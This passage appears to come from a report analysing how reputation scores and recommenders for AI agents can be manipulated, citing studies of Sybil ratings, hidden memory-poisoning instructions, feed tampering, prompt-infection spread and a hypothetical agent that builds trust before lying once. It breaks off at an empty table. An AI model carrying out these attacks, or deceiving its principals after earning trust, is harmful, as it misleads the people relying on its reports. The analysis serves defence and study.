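Prost cites a proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no symmetric reputation formula can be safe from Sybil identities. A formula is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the raters are. An attacker could register enough identities to copy the entire network, ratings included, and the copy of the best agent would score as highly as the original. An anchor breaks the symmetry because the attacker cannot copy it. This makes protection possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Prost lists EigenTrust among the systems that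 are still vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

### Ratings on a public registry

The best field evidence comes from ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where agents that have never met can look each other up and leave ratings. The registries run on blockchains, shared ledgers that anyone can read and no single operator controls. Agents and reviewers use accounts called wallets, which anyone can create.

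For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch, in late January and early February 2026, to 13 May. They also retrieved the files describing each agent, the fees for each transaction and records of many of the payments to agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
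| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of forging or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

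Most registered agents were placeholders. Few declared a service, and the share that did is only a rough guide to how many were live, since a declared service might not respond. An empty registration is not necessarily suspicious, because owners may reserve names for later and platforms may register agents for customers. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

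An attack costs so little because a reviewer pays only the network fee for a rating. The registry bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can avoid this by using a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needed only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. The calculation covers only categories that seemed to use a 0-to-100 scale and leaves out the cost of setting up a new wallet.

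A single rating can also destroy a good reputation, because the registry accepts values far outside any normal scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the median agent could still buy a score of 90.

Some averages mean little even without an attacker, because the same field can hold a score out of five, a yes-or-no answer, a response time or an amount of money. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were revenue figures. An agent that averages everything would treat a supplier's sales in dollars as a high rating.

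ERC-8004 is designed for users to select reviewers they trust, and it warns that averaging all the ratings invites Sybil attacks. However, the services for judging reviewers did not yet exist, so a buyer's agent had little basis for choosing which reviewers to trust.

The amounts at stake were also small. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of an attack, but it would hardly justify much effort. They did not examine whether forged ratings had cost anyone money.

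### What shared funding can prove

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including sources on another of the three blockchains.

Shared funding suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Many unrelated people buy their first currency from the same exchange, which may pay them all from one wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, as funding sources. An exchange usually pays customers from an ordinary account, so this would not exclude exchanges. Tracing the funding back several steps increases the chance of reaching a source that unrelated accounts share.

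A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the rule catches every coordinated reviewer but also wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the independent ones. The true share of coordinated reviewers is then

(flagged share − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If *f* were 50%, the true shares would be 47% on Ethereum, 18% on BNB Smart Chain and 81% on Base. The 50% is invented, but anyone who relies on the flagged shares needs an estimate of *f*.

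The basic rule can also miss attackers because it ignores funding through smart contracts. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets this way, and Xiong and colleagues found the operator by tracing who had used the contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more. A company that monitors agents might legitimately run many wallets, but it would have little reason to abandon them after ten perfect ratings.

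Other flagged groups are harder to interpret. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that blockchain's total. Nearly three quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, which looks automated, but 70 is an odd choice for someone trying to promote an agent. Among agents on that blockchain that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 9.1 points. On Ethereum, it lowered the median score by 11.0 points. Flagged ratings can therefore lower an agent's score as well as raise it, whether or not anyone intended harm.

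Regardless of who controls the wallets, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain came without proof of a payment or a link to a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that x402, a payment system for agents, relies on. Some ratings, such as a report that an agent fails to respond, don't require a purchase. Even so, a buyer could confirm hardly any of the ratings on these blockchains as the opinion of a real customer.

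### Counting owners instead of accounts

The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned from it that the platform's 1.5 million agents belonged to 17,000 human owners. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple automated loop, and the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI system or a person with a script.

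Moltbook's agents vote on each other's posts and earn a score called karma, and each owner had 88 of these potential voters on average.

The figures behind the average vary widely, and most accounts did little. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 184,909 agents that posted or commented during the platform's first eight months, or about 12% of those registered. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the two weeks studied, with less than a second between coordinated actions. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. An idle account does not distort a score, but its owner can start using it at any time.

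Li also used timing to estimate which agents ran on their own. Agents on Moltbook normally wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 54.8% were irregular and 15.3% were regular. Technical faults could also cause irregular posting. The method also does not show which agents share an owner, which matters more for a rating system than whether a person or a program wrote a review.

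An attacker could also have stolen a reputation on Moltbook. Moltbook's database contained the access keys of every agent, including those with the most karma, so anyone who found it could have posted under a trusted name. Wiz reported the fault, and Moltbook fixed it within hours. Even perfect detection of false ratings would not have prevented such a theft, because the stolen karma might have been genuine.

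### Speaking through a respected agent

EigenTrust assumes that members who provide good files also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. In their simulation, some malicious members acted as spies. They provided only real files, so their own records did not expose them, and they gave all their trust to accomplices that provided fakes. By supplying about 500 real files, the attackers got others to download around 5,000 fakes. Attackers that each mixed real and fake files got about 2,500 fakes downloaded for the same effort.

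A careless agent can do similar damage. In the four-agent network, with the auditor still as the anchor, if the buyer gives Shell 1 half its trust instead of 10%, the two shells' combined score rises from 15% to 47%, though neither has done any more work. The auditor's trust in the buyer passes on to the shells, even though the auditor never rated them.

Trust can also pass along a chain of requests. Suppose the committee's security agent asks a respected testing firm's agent about Birch. The testing firm's agent passes the job to a subcontractor's agent, which nobody has checked, and returns the subcontractor's answer that Birch has "no serious flaws". The committee gives this answer the weight it would give the testing firm's own work. The provenance record should therefore name who did the work as well as who delivered the result.

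Shared reputation systems could spread such errors further. Reid and colleagues point to Project NANDA, an MIT effort to build an agent registry that many institutions would run together. The reputation data would come from agents' reports about one another, so the agents being assessed could collude to skew it. No single operator would be responsible for the resulting scores.

One remedy is to score each agent separately on the quality of its work and the accuracy of its ratings. A spy could then earn a high score for its work without gaining any say over its accomplices' reputations. But scoring a rater's accuracy requires later evidence about the agents it rated, and new raters have no such evidence yet.

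### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

John Douceur, who named the Sybil attack, showed that no system can fully prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that when new names are easy to get, members have to distrust all newcomers, which wastes the efforts of the honest ones. They propose giving each participant one free name that it cannot replace, but somebody must then make sure that nobody gets a second.

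| Remedy | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest newcomer | Way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A verified owner for each rating that counts | Documents, delay and loss of anonymity | Shell companies; stolen accounts |
| Deposits | Money for each identity | Money tied up before the first sale | Fraud that nobody can prove |
| Ratings tied to proven transactions | Fees on sham purchases | No score until somebody takes a chance on it | Buying from oneself |
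| Limits on passing trust on | Direct links to trusted members | A low score if no trusted member knows it | Corrupting a trusted member |

Weak identity checks mostly inconvenience honest people. In 2003, Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers solve a puzzle that computers could not, such as reading distorted text. Moltbook requires its agents to solve a similar puzzle before posting, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that a person or a language model can get past it. A company registration check is harder to evade and adds little work for an established business, though it may exclude a small developer or a reviewer who needs anonymity.

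If each customer had to deposit $500, Birch's twelve invented customers would tie up $6,000, compared with $500 for an honest customer. But if Birch's seller gets the money back a year later, it loses only the use of the money for that year. A deposit deters fraud only if cheats risk losing it, and that requires proof that they cheated. In Prost's simulations of a system with such deposits, disputes over criticism were rarely settled because the evidence was seldom available.

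A deposit should buy entry to the system but no extra influence. Prost cites the social network Steemit, where users with larger stakes have more heavily weighted votes, so wealthy users can buy influence. Xiong and colleagues suggest making influence more expensive as the value at risk rises, either by requiring a deposit that cheats forfeit or by weighting ratings by the amount the reviewer has paid. Weighting by payment would favour large customers over small ones.

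Proof of a transaction shows that money moved, but not that the buyer and seller were independent. If Birch's seller buys twelve licences from itself at $10,000 each through a marketplace that charges 3%, it loses $3,600 in fees and gets the rest back. That could be worthwhile if it wins a large contract. Counting only ratings backed by such proof also leaves an honest newcomer without a score until it finds a first customer. On ERC-8004, this rule would currently exclude nearly every rating. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a less strict first step, in which the registry reports ratings with evidence separately from those without.

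Limiting how far trust spreads reduces the damage from careless members. In the four-agent network with the careless buyer, raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the shells' score from 47% to 14%. But it also cuts the chance that the inspector follows three links in a row before returning to the anchor from 51% to 12.5%, so an honest supplier three steps from a pre-trusted member loses most of its score too and becomes harder to find.

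EigenTrust reserves a 10% chance of selection for members with no score, to help newcomers. Without a cost of entry, an attacker can take over most of this reserve by creating fake newcomers. One honest newcomer competing with 99 fake ones can expect about 0.1% of requests. Some cost of entry can therefore help honest newcomers, as long as it is low enough for them to pay.

### Recalculating Birch's score

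The committee's owner can use these ideas without redesigning the rating service, by asking for the individual ratings behind each score, the owner of every rating agent, and evidence of a purchase. Suppose the twelve customers that rated Birch 100 all paid their registration fees from one account. Birch's score then depends on how the reference agent treats those customers.

| Treatment of the twelve linked ratings | Birch's score |
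|---|---|
| Average all 18 ratings | 90 |
| Take the median of all 18 ratings | 100 |
| Count the linked ratings as one | 74 |
| Leave them out | 70 |

The median is a common defence against extreme values, and Xiong and colleagues recommend it or a similar method for ERC-8004. It protects a score only while most ratings are honest. Here it makes the result worse, because two thirds of the ratings are fake. Rated agents on ERC-8004 averaged two to seven ratings each, depending on the blockchain, so an attacker could often outnumber the honest reviewers with a few wallets.

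Counting linked ratings as one is a reasonable default when common control is likely but unproven. If the twelve customers are branches of one real company, its opinion still counts once. If they are unrelated businesses that used the same payment provider, the committee has undervalued Birch, but by less than if it had discarded all twelve ratings.

The reference agent should report this range and the number of apparently independent owners instead of a single score. If the committee would choose Birch at 90 but reject it at 70, a person should check with some of the twelve customers before the vote, using contact details that did not come from Birch's seller.

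## Checking who controls what agents are recommended

Cedar's high ratings don't help if the committee never hears of Cedar. The registry lists 60 suppliers and the recommender forwards only 4 to the committee, so it excludes 56 before any agent has read a document.

A recommender can also select messages within a discussion. The seven committee members read all of each other's messages, but a larger group may write more than a language model can usefully read, so software has to choose what each agent sees. Whoever controls that software can decide whose arguments the agents read before they vote, although they cannot add a supplier to the shortlist.

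### Buying a place on the shortlist

Collaborative filtering, a common way to draw up a shortlist, recommends whatever similar customers have bought. Suppose the company already uses an accounting program called Elm. Among Elm's other customers, 40 use Cedar and 25 use Birch, so a recommender that counts these shared customers ranks Cedar higher. If Birch's seller registers 16 fake customers that appear to use both Elm and Birch, Birch moves ahead by 41 to 40.

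Researchers have studied fake-profile attacks, also known as shilling, since at least 2004. According to *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, 2026), these attacks typically aimed to promote an item to all of a system's users. Attackers don't need access to the agents that receive the recommendation, and the promoted item looks like an ordinary popular one.

A seller can also target the text that a recommender reads. A language model that ranks products or picks a tool often relies on a description that the provider wrote. *ANTIDOTE* (2026), which proposes a defence for recommenders that run on agents, cites earlier work in which specially optimised product descriptions changed a language model's ranking. It focuses on repeated praise, which can change a ranking even if it describes no feature of the product. The defence merges claims about specific features so that repetition has less effect.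 A false but specific claim, such as Birch's audit, could still get through. This work concerns products, but tools probably have the same weakness, because agents also use descriptions to choose them.

Some companies try to influence an assistant's memory instead of a registry. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different instructions from 31 companies telling AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor, and they hid most of the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Anyone can download ready-made tools for adding such buttons to a website.

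These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many recommendations changed. It notes that the instructions' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. When they work, they can bias the choice even if the shortlist is honest. A research agent that remembers Birch's website as authoritative would receive the same four names and still favour Birch. Microsoft adds that an assistant's trust in a website may extend to comments that visitors leave there. Before a purchase, the committee's owner can read each agent's saved memories and delete any that nobody in the company intended to create.

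### What it costs to fake popularity

Payments look like better evidence than reviews because a customer has to spend money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether payment records alone can produce a ranking that resists Sybil identities. Unlike the ERC-8004 registries, their system needs no reviews. They collected 66,073,201 payments that agents made through x402 between 23 March and 26 August 2026, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers of online services. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

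The simplest ranking counts how often customers use each provider. An attacker can raise its own provider's count by inventing customers that pay it, and loses only the transaction fees. Ramji and colleagues put the average fee at $0.017.

Collaborative filtering is a little harder to manipulate, because it counts only customers who have also paid a provider that the buyer uses. Each fake customer has to make a tiny payment to one of those providers and another to the attacker's provider, which costs little more than two fees. If the ranking adds up how much shared customers spend, one fake customer is enough, because it can pay the attacker's provider a large sum and the attacker keeps the money.

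### Making the attacker pay

Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. Pipes run from the buyer to the providers it has paid, from those providers to their other customers, and from those customers to the provider the buyer is considering. That provider's rating is the maximum flow, which is the largest amount that could flow through the pipes from the buyer to the provider.

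Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $6 and a mapping service $4, and trusts both. An attacker invents a hundred customers and has each pay the attacker's own provider $1,000. This costs only fees and creates strong links between the fake customers and the provider, but none of the buyer's trust reaches the provider through them until the fake customers also pay the translation or mapping service.

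If the fake customers pay the two services $4 in total, at most $4 can flow, so a rating of $4 costs at least $4. The attacker does not get this money back, because it has gone to honest businesses. If the fake customers pay each service $50, the buyer's own payments limit the rating to $6 + $4 = $10, however much more the attacker spends.

The $10 limit also makes the rating less useful, because many honest providers reach the same limit. In the test, 78% of buyers had ties between candidates. Ramji and colleagues therefore designed two looser versions without the $10 limit. Summed flow lets every shared customer draw on the buyer's payments separately, and amplified flow pools these separate allowances. In the example, two fake customers that each pay the services $6 and $4 can produce a rating of $20, but this costs the attacker $20. Each dollar of forged rating therefore still costs at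 least a dollar.

To test accuracy, Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. The test covers only the 813 of 136,646 buyers who paid a new provider that already had at least two customers. Their lists averaged 381 candidate providers. Ramji and colleagues then calculated the cheapest way to push an attacker's provider to the top of all 813 lists.

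| Basis of the ranking | Buyer's next provider came first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a top-25 place on every list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

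The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. An attacker would have to spend 20% of that to reach first place under amplified flow, compared with 0.9% when the ranking counts shared customers. The two methods are about equally accurate. Ramji and colleagues also report 23.6% accuracy for amplified flow, but they weighted payments differently there than when they measured attack costs.

The figure for usage may be too high. It is based on 12.8 million fees, but *Anduin* defines usage as the number of distinct buyers, and the market had only 136,646 buyers in that period. If the ranking counted buyers, first place could cost at most about $2,300. Lower places are cheap either way, and an agent can make a shortlist without ranking first.

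An attacker with a single target also pays a much smaller share of what that target has spent. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on its recommendation list costs $291 under amplified flow, or 2.3% of that amount. If recommendations are based on counting shared customers, first place costs $1.86. Even $8,259 would be a small price for winning a large contract, so this protection is better suited to one-cent purchases than to choosing a payroll supplier.

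Accuracy here means predicting what a buyer does next. A ranking that correctly predicted a bad purchase would count as a success.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. Suppose the attacker secretly owns the translation service. Fake customers can then pay it any amount, and the attacker keeps the money. With plain maximum flow, the buyer's own $6 still limits how much this can raise the rating. Summed and amplified flow have no such limit, so each fake customer could add $6 to the rating for about three cents in fees. An attacker could therefore make a few honest sales to the buyer first, then inflate the rating cheaply.

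Ramji and colleagues did this research at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that most x402 payments use. Circle could benefit if payment records became a standard source of reputation. But the payments are on public blockchains, so outsiders can check the results.

A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers, but that gives control back to whoever draws up the list. The committee has a similar problem, because a company that rarely buys payroll software has few relevant payments to base ratings on.

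### How a feed changes trust weights

A recommender could still influence the discussion once the committee has its four names. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) uses a simple model of this, in which simulated agents move towards the average of the posts they see, ignoring any that are too far from their own view. Every remaining post counts equally, so a peer's trust weight is the share of those posts that come from it.

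Suppose the committee's agents behaved this way and ignored nothing. If the feed displays the attacker's message twice, the attacker's trust weight rises from 1/6 to 2/7 (0.286), even though no agent has become more trusting or less stubborn. The new weight is above the committee's takeover threshold of 0.255.

The table uses the earlier formula for the attacker's share of the honest agents' views. The honest agents initially give Birch a 20% chance of being better than Cedar, and the attacker insists that Birch is better.

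| What each honest agent sees | Attacker's trust weight | Attacker's eventual share of honest views | Chance the honest agents finally give Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every peer once | 0.167 | 32% | 45% |
| The attacker twice, the others once | 0.286 | 44% | 56% |
| The attacker three times, the others once | 0.375 | 51% | 61% |
| The attacker and only two of the other five | 0.333 | 48% | 59% |

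Doubling one message turns six votes for Cedar into six votes for Birch if the discussion runs long enough. After the committee's two rounds, the honest agents would have reached only 41%, so limiting the rounds still helps. The attack in the last row may be the hardest to notice, because every message is genuine and appears once, and an agent cannot know what it missed.

Real language models can move away from an opinion they read instead of averaging it with their own. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) showed three models messages from people with various opinions. After reading a message from the opposite side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27–40% of cases, depending on the model. Showing an attacker's messages more often could therefore push some agents away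 from the attacker's opinion, an effect that a positive trust weight cannot represent.

When a message in favour of remote work also insulted people who disagreed, its average pull on opponents fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who controls a feed might therefore gain more by showing a rival's rudest message than by repeating an ally's best one.

### An attack on one agent's feed

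Xing and colleagues tested an attacker who has no control over the recommender and can only publish posts. Their target was a single agent that reads and likes posts on a simulated social network. The recommender gives each post a score:

score = similarity to the agent's profile × (1 + average similarity to the posts it recently liked)

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.40 to the posts the agent has just liked. Its score is 0.80 × 1.40, or 1.12. A planted post has a similarity of only 0.62 to the profile but 0.90 to the liked posts. It scores 0.62 × 1.90, or 1.18, and takes the ordinary post's place.

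The attacker exploits this by planting a series of posts that starts close to the agent's interests and gradually moves away from them. Each time the agent likes a post, the next one in the series becomes more likely to appear. The attacker knows the agent's profile and publishes all the posts at once, without seeing how the agent responds.

Xing and colleagues ran the attack on 50 user profiles with 2,000 ordinary posts and several language models, including GPT-5.4. The recommender then selected planted posts that would not have qualified without the likes, because they were too unlike the agent's profile. The simulation left out other users' likes and the age of posts, either of which might have pushed planted posts out of the feed.

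A recommender can reduce the risk by giving past likes less weight. If they counted one fifth as much in the example, the ordinary post would score higher, 0.86 to 0.73. But the feed would adapt more slowly to real changes in what an agent needs.

This attack changes what one agent sees and likes. To change a group's beliefs, that agent would have to accept the planted content and then persuade its peers.

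### Simulations of whole groups

Xu and colleagues list tampering with a recommendation algorithm as a way to manipulate a group, citing a 2024 work by Ferraro and co-authors. That work appears to be *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations* (Ferraro, Galli and colleagues, 2024), which describes a simulation with no attacker.

Ferraro and colleagues built 100 agents, 73 Republican and 27 Democratic, from posts that real Twitter users wrote before and after the 2020 US election. The agents ran on a model with 7 billion parameters and took ten turns each. The recommender showed them posts that matched their preferences in one run and picked posts at random in three others.

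| | Matching posts | Random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reshared another agent's post | 50.6% | 8.0–8.4% |
| Actions that published something new | 38.9% | 89.1–90.1% |
| Agents that kept their political leaning | 88% | 86–89% |

The recommender strongly affected what the agents passed on but had almost no effect on which side they took. When shown matching posts, the agents also formed fewer links across party lines. The result gives little support to the idea that controlling a feed controls what agents believe, although the program that judged their leanings was only 91% accurate and could have missed small changes.

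Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that recommendations can make agents' opinions more polarised. They simulated 100 agents discussing remote work for 200 steps, and repeated this ten times. Their recommender either added connections between similar agents or showed each post to four extra readers. They measured polarisation as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them.

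Part of that increase came from agents reading more. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared the groups after the same number of message deliveries, the difference shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes produced less polarisation than moderate numbers, perhaps because they brought opposing agents into contact.

Zhao and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on whether agents can repost what they receive. Their 500 simulated agents follow fixed rules and do not use language models. When similar agents clustered together before their opinions diverged, the group nearly always reached consensus if nobody could repost. With reposting, many of these groups split into camps. An attacker who controlled only the recommender would have trouble predicting whether a group would agree or split.

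None of these three simulations includes an attacker. They show that a recommender can make views converge or divide, but an attacker needs a group to settle on one particular view. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) comes closer because it includes adversaries, but it examines how their strategies affect polarisation. A more divided group would suit Alder but not Birch, and it has not necessarily moved towards the attacker's choice.

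*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best hint that a feed can move a group's average view. The platform in this study uses a learning program to adjust what simulated users see. In one test, 20% of users began by posting a false claim. The share of misinformed users was 40% without the program and 24% with it. An attacker with the same controls could presumably try to spread a claim instead of limiting it.

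In another test, the program's goal was to get users with opposing views on abortion law to interact. Such interactions rose from 4% to 56% of the total. The users' average position also moved from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the program was not instructed to move it. A different learning method raised these interactions to 50% and left the average at 0.03. Controlling exposure can evidently shift a group's average position a long way, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether anyone could choose the direction of the shift.

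### How far to trust these simulations

Small details can change the outcome of a simulated society. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. They described the agents' personality either in a paragraph or in bullet points with the same meaning. With GPT-5.2, the bullet points cut cooperation by 76 percentage points. Switching the format changed cooperation by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

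A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format makes no difference. This is a reason not to rely on Ferraro and colleagues' result, which comes from one model and a single run with matching posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they found broadly the same pattern with three models, four topics and two kinds of network. But they gave their agents no memory, so they cannot show what happens when an agent reads the same claim repeatedly.

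Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. Increasing the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. Starting with a network slightly more sorted by opinion had a larger effect, raising the share from 46.2% to 54.2%. The simulation kept every agent's opinion fixed, so these figures measure who interacts with whom, not how beliefs change.

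A published simulation gives the committee's owner a reason to run a test, but it is a poor substitute for one. The owner should run the test with the committee's own models and instructions, then repeat it with the instructions reworded.

### Tracing control of the committee's recommender

The owner can begin by asking the registry's operator which factors determine a supplier's rank, who can change each of them, and whether suppliers pay for their position. If the ranking uses customer counts or descriptions, a supplier could raise its rank by inventing customers or wording its description cleverly. If the operator will not answer, the owner should treat the shortlist as advertising.

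An ordinary program can then check all sixty suppliers against the company's written requirements, such as price and the countries where it has staff. If twelve qualify, the owner can ask why the recommender left eight of them out of its four recommendations. Reserving one of the four places for a random choice is a weaker check. If the recommender has wrongly left out Cedar, a random draw from the 57 suppliers outside its top three would pick Cedar less than 2% of the time, compared with 11% for a draw from the nine remaining qualified suppliers.

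If software selects which messages agents see during the discussion, it should record the messages it showed each agent and the ones it left out. The owner can then count how often each agent's messages were shown and look for an agent whose messages appeared unusually often. Some differences have innocent causes. For example, a security question should bring up more messages from the security agent.

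Replaying a past discussion can show whether the differences affected the decision. The owner reruns it many times with the original feed and many times with every message displayed once to every agent. Many runs are needed because a language model may answer differently each time. If Birch wins 24 of 30 discussions with the original feed and 9 of 30 without it, the feed is influencing the decision, and the owner needs to find out who configured it.

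## Limiting what an agent gains by earning trust slowly

Removing forged ratings or correcting a biased recommender doesn't protect a group from an agent that has earned its score and plans to misuse it once.

Suppose the committee's security agent comes from an outside firm that secretly works for Birch. For several months it reviews small purchases, such as a calendar plug-in, and its warnings prove right. Its peers give its opinion more weight, and the company gives it access to more systems so that its reviews can be more thorough. The agent lies for the first time when the payroll decision comes up, because that is when a lie would help Birch most. It reports that Birch has no serious flaws.

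Until then, the agent behaves exactly as an honest one would, so its record gives no warning.

### What one betrayal does to a score

The beta reputation score is a simple way to turn a record into a number:

score = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

A new agent starts with a score of 0.5. After 98 successes, its score is 99/100, or 0.99. One betrayal lowers it only to 0.98. After ten betrayals it is exactly 0.9, and the eleventh takes it below 0.9. A buyer that requires a score of at least 0.9 would therefore still deal with an agent that had cheated ten others.

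The score reacts faster to new behavior if old records fade. Suppose the rating service multiplies all earlier successes and failures by 0.9 before it adds each new result. A long clean record then counts as only ten successes, and the score cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. One betrayal lowers it to 10/12, or about 0.83. But an honest agent that makes one mistake drops just as far and needs 16 clean interactions to return to 0.9.

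An attacker can also behave well for 17 interactions after each betrayal, which returns its trust score to 0.9 and lets it cheat once in every 18 interactions indefinitely.

The service could instead keep the whole record and count each failure as twenty failures. The table compares the three rules for an agent with 98 successes.

| Rule | Score before any betrayal | Score after one betrayal | Betrayals needed to fall below 0.9 | Clean interactions needed to return to 0.9 after one |
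|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result counts equally | 0.99 | 0.98 | 11 | 0 |
| Old results fade by a factor of 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 1 | 16 |
| Each failure counts as twenty | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1 | 90 |

The heavy penalty affects newcomers most. An agent with eight successes has a score of 0.9, and a single failure counted as twenty cuts it to 0.3. The same failure leaves a veteran just below 0.83, although the veteran probably has access to more.

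None of these rules prevents the first betrayal, because the score is above 0.9 until it happens. A score of 0.99 is a reasonable forecast if the next job resembles the earlier ones and failures occur by chance. But an attacker chooses which job to fail, so its chance of failing the most valuable one may be close to 100%.

### Buying a large decision with small jobs

The formula counts every job equally, whatever its value. An agent can therefore do 98 one-dollar jobs and use the resulting score to influence a $10,000 decision. Even if each job costs the agent two dollars to do, it loses only $98 in total. If the jobs are profitable, it builds the score at no net cost.

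Weighting each result by its value would penalize the betrayal properly, cutting the score from 0.99 to 0.01 after the $10,000 failure, but the money would already be gone.

A better approach is to measure an agent's record against the value of the decision. For a $10,000 decision, $98 of successful work counts as 0.0098 of a success, which gives a score of 0.502, almost the same as a newcomer's. The agent would need eight successful jobs of $10,000 each to reach 0.9. This makes the attack slower and riskier, but it also keeps honest agents that have done only small jobs out of larger ones.

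Reputation restrains an agent only if the agent would lose more than it gains by betraying someone's trust. Suppose it makes ten cents of profit on each one-dollar job and expects to do another 1,000. Losing its reputation would cost it $100, so a betrayal worth $10,000 would gain it a hundred times what it loses. A company can use this comparison to limit what it entrusts to an agent. However, the company has to guess the attacker's gain, and an agent that works for Birch may not take its own future business into account.

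### Whether experiments show agents exploiting earned trust

Xu and colleagues state that malicious agents can build trust over successive rounds of interaction, "ultimately achieving profound system penetration". They cite four works for this claim, but none of them tests slowly earned trust.

Two of the four papers study attacks that copy themselves from agent to agent. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) placed malicious instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages. The first agent to read them could immediately fall under the attacker's control and pass them on. They also simulated a town of ten agents, one of which was compromised from the start, and all ten were infected by about the fifth turn. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put a doctored image into the memory of one of a million agents. The agents then chatted in random pairs, and nearly all were infected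 after 27 to 31 rounds. The mathematical model behind that result includes probabilities of infection and recovery but not trust, so an agent is as likely to catch the image from a stranger as from a long-standing partner.

The nearest thing to trust in Lee and Tiwari's town is the importance score that agents give their memories, which affects what they recall later. When the malicious message manipulated this score, the infection spread to every agent. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. But the message's score came from its wording, not from its sender's past behavior.

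In a 2024 experiment on false facts by Ju and colleagues, honest agents accepted more falsehoods as the conversation went on. This comes closer to testing the effect of slowly earned trust, but the attacking agent held its false belief from the start and never built up a record of correct answers. Longer conversations also contained more repetition and more invented evidence, either of which could explain the increase.

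The fourth work, the social network simulation by Ferraro and colleagues, has no attacker. Xu and colleagues may have meant to cite something else, because they also credit Ferraro with M-Spoiler, an attack that prepares a disruptive message by having a malicious agent argue with a stubborn copy of itself. As Xu and colleagues describe it, M-Spoiler doesn't involve earned trust either.

The claim could still be true. To test it, researchers could have one agent answer many questions correctly and then make a false statement. They would measure the effect of its record by comparing how often its peers accept the statement from that agent and from a newcomer.

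### Cases in which people gave the trust

There is much stronger evidence that attackers can exploit people by earning their trust slowly. XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan became one of its maintainers and then added a backdoor, which let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes the steps.

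| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
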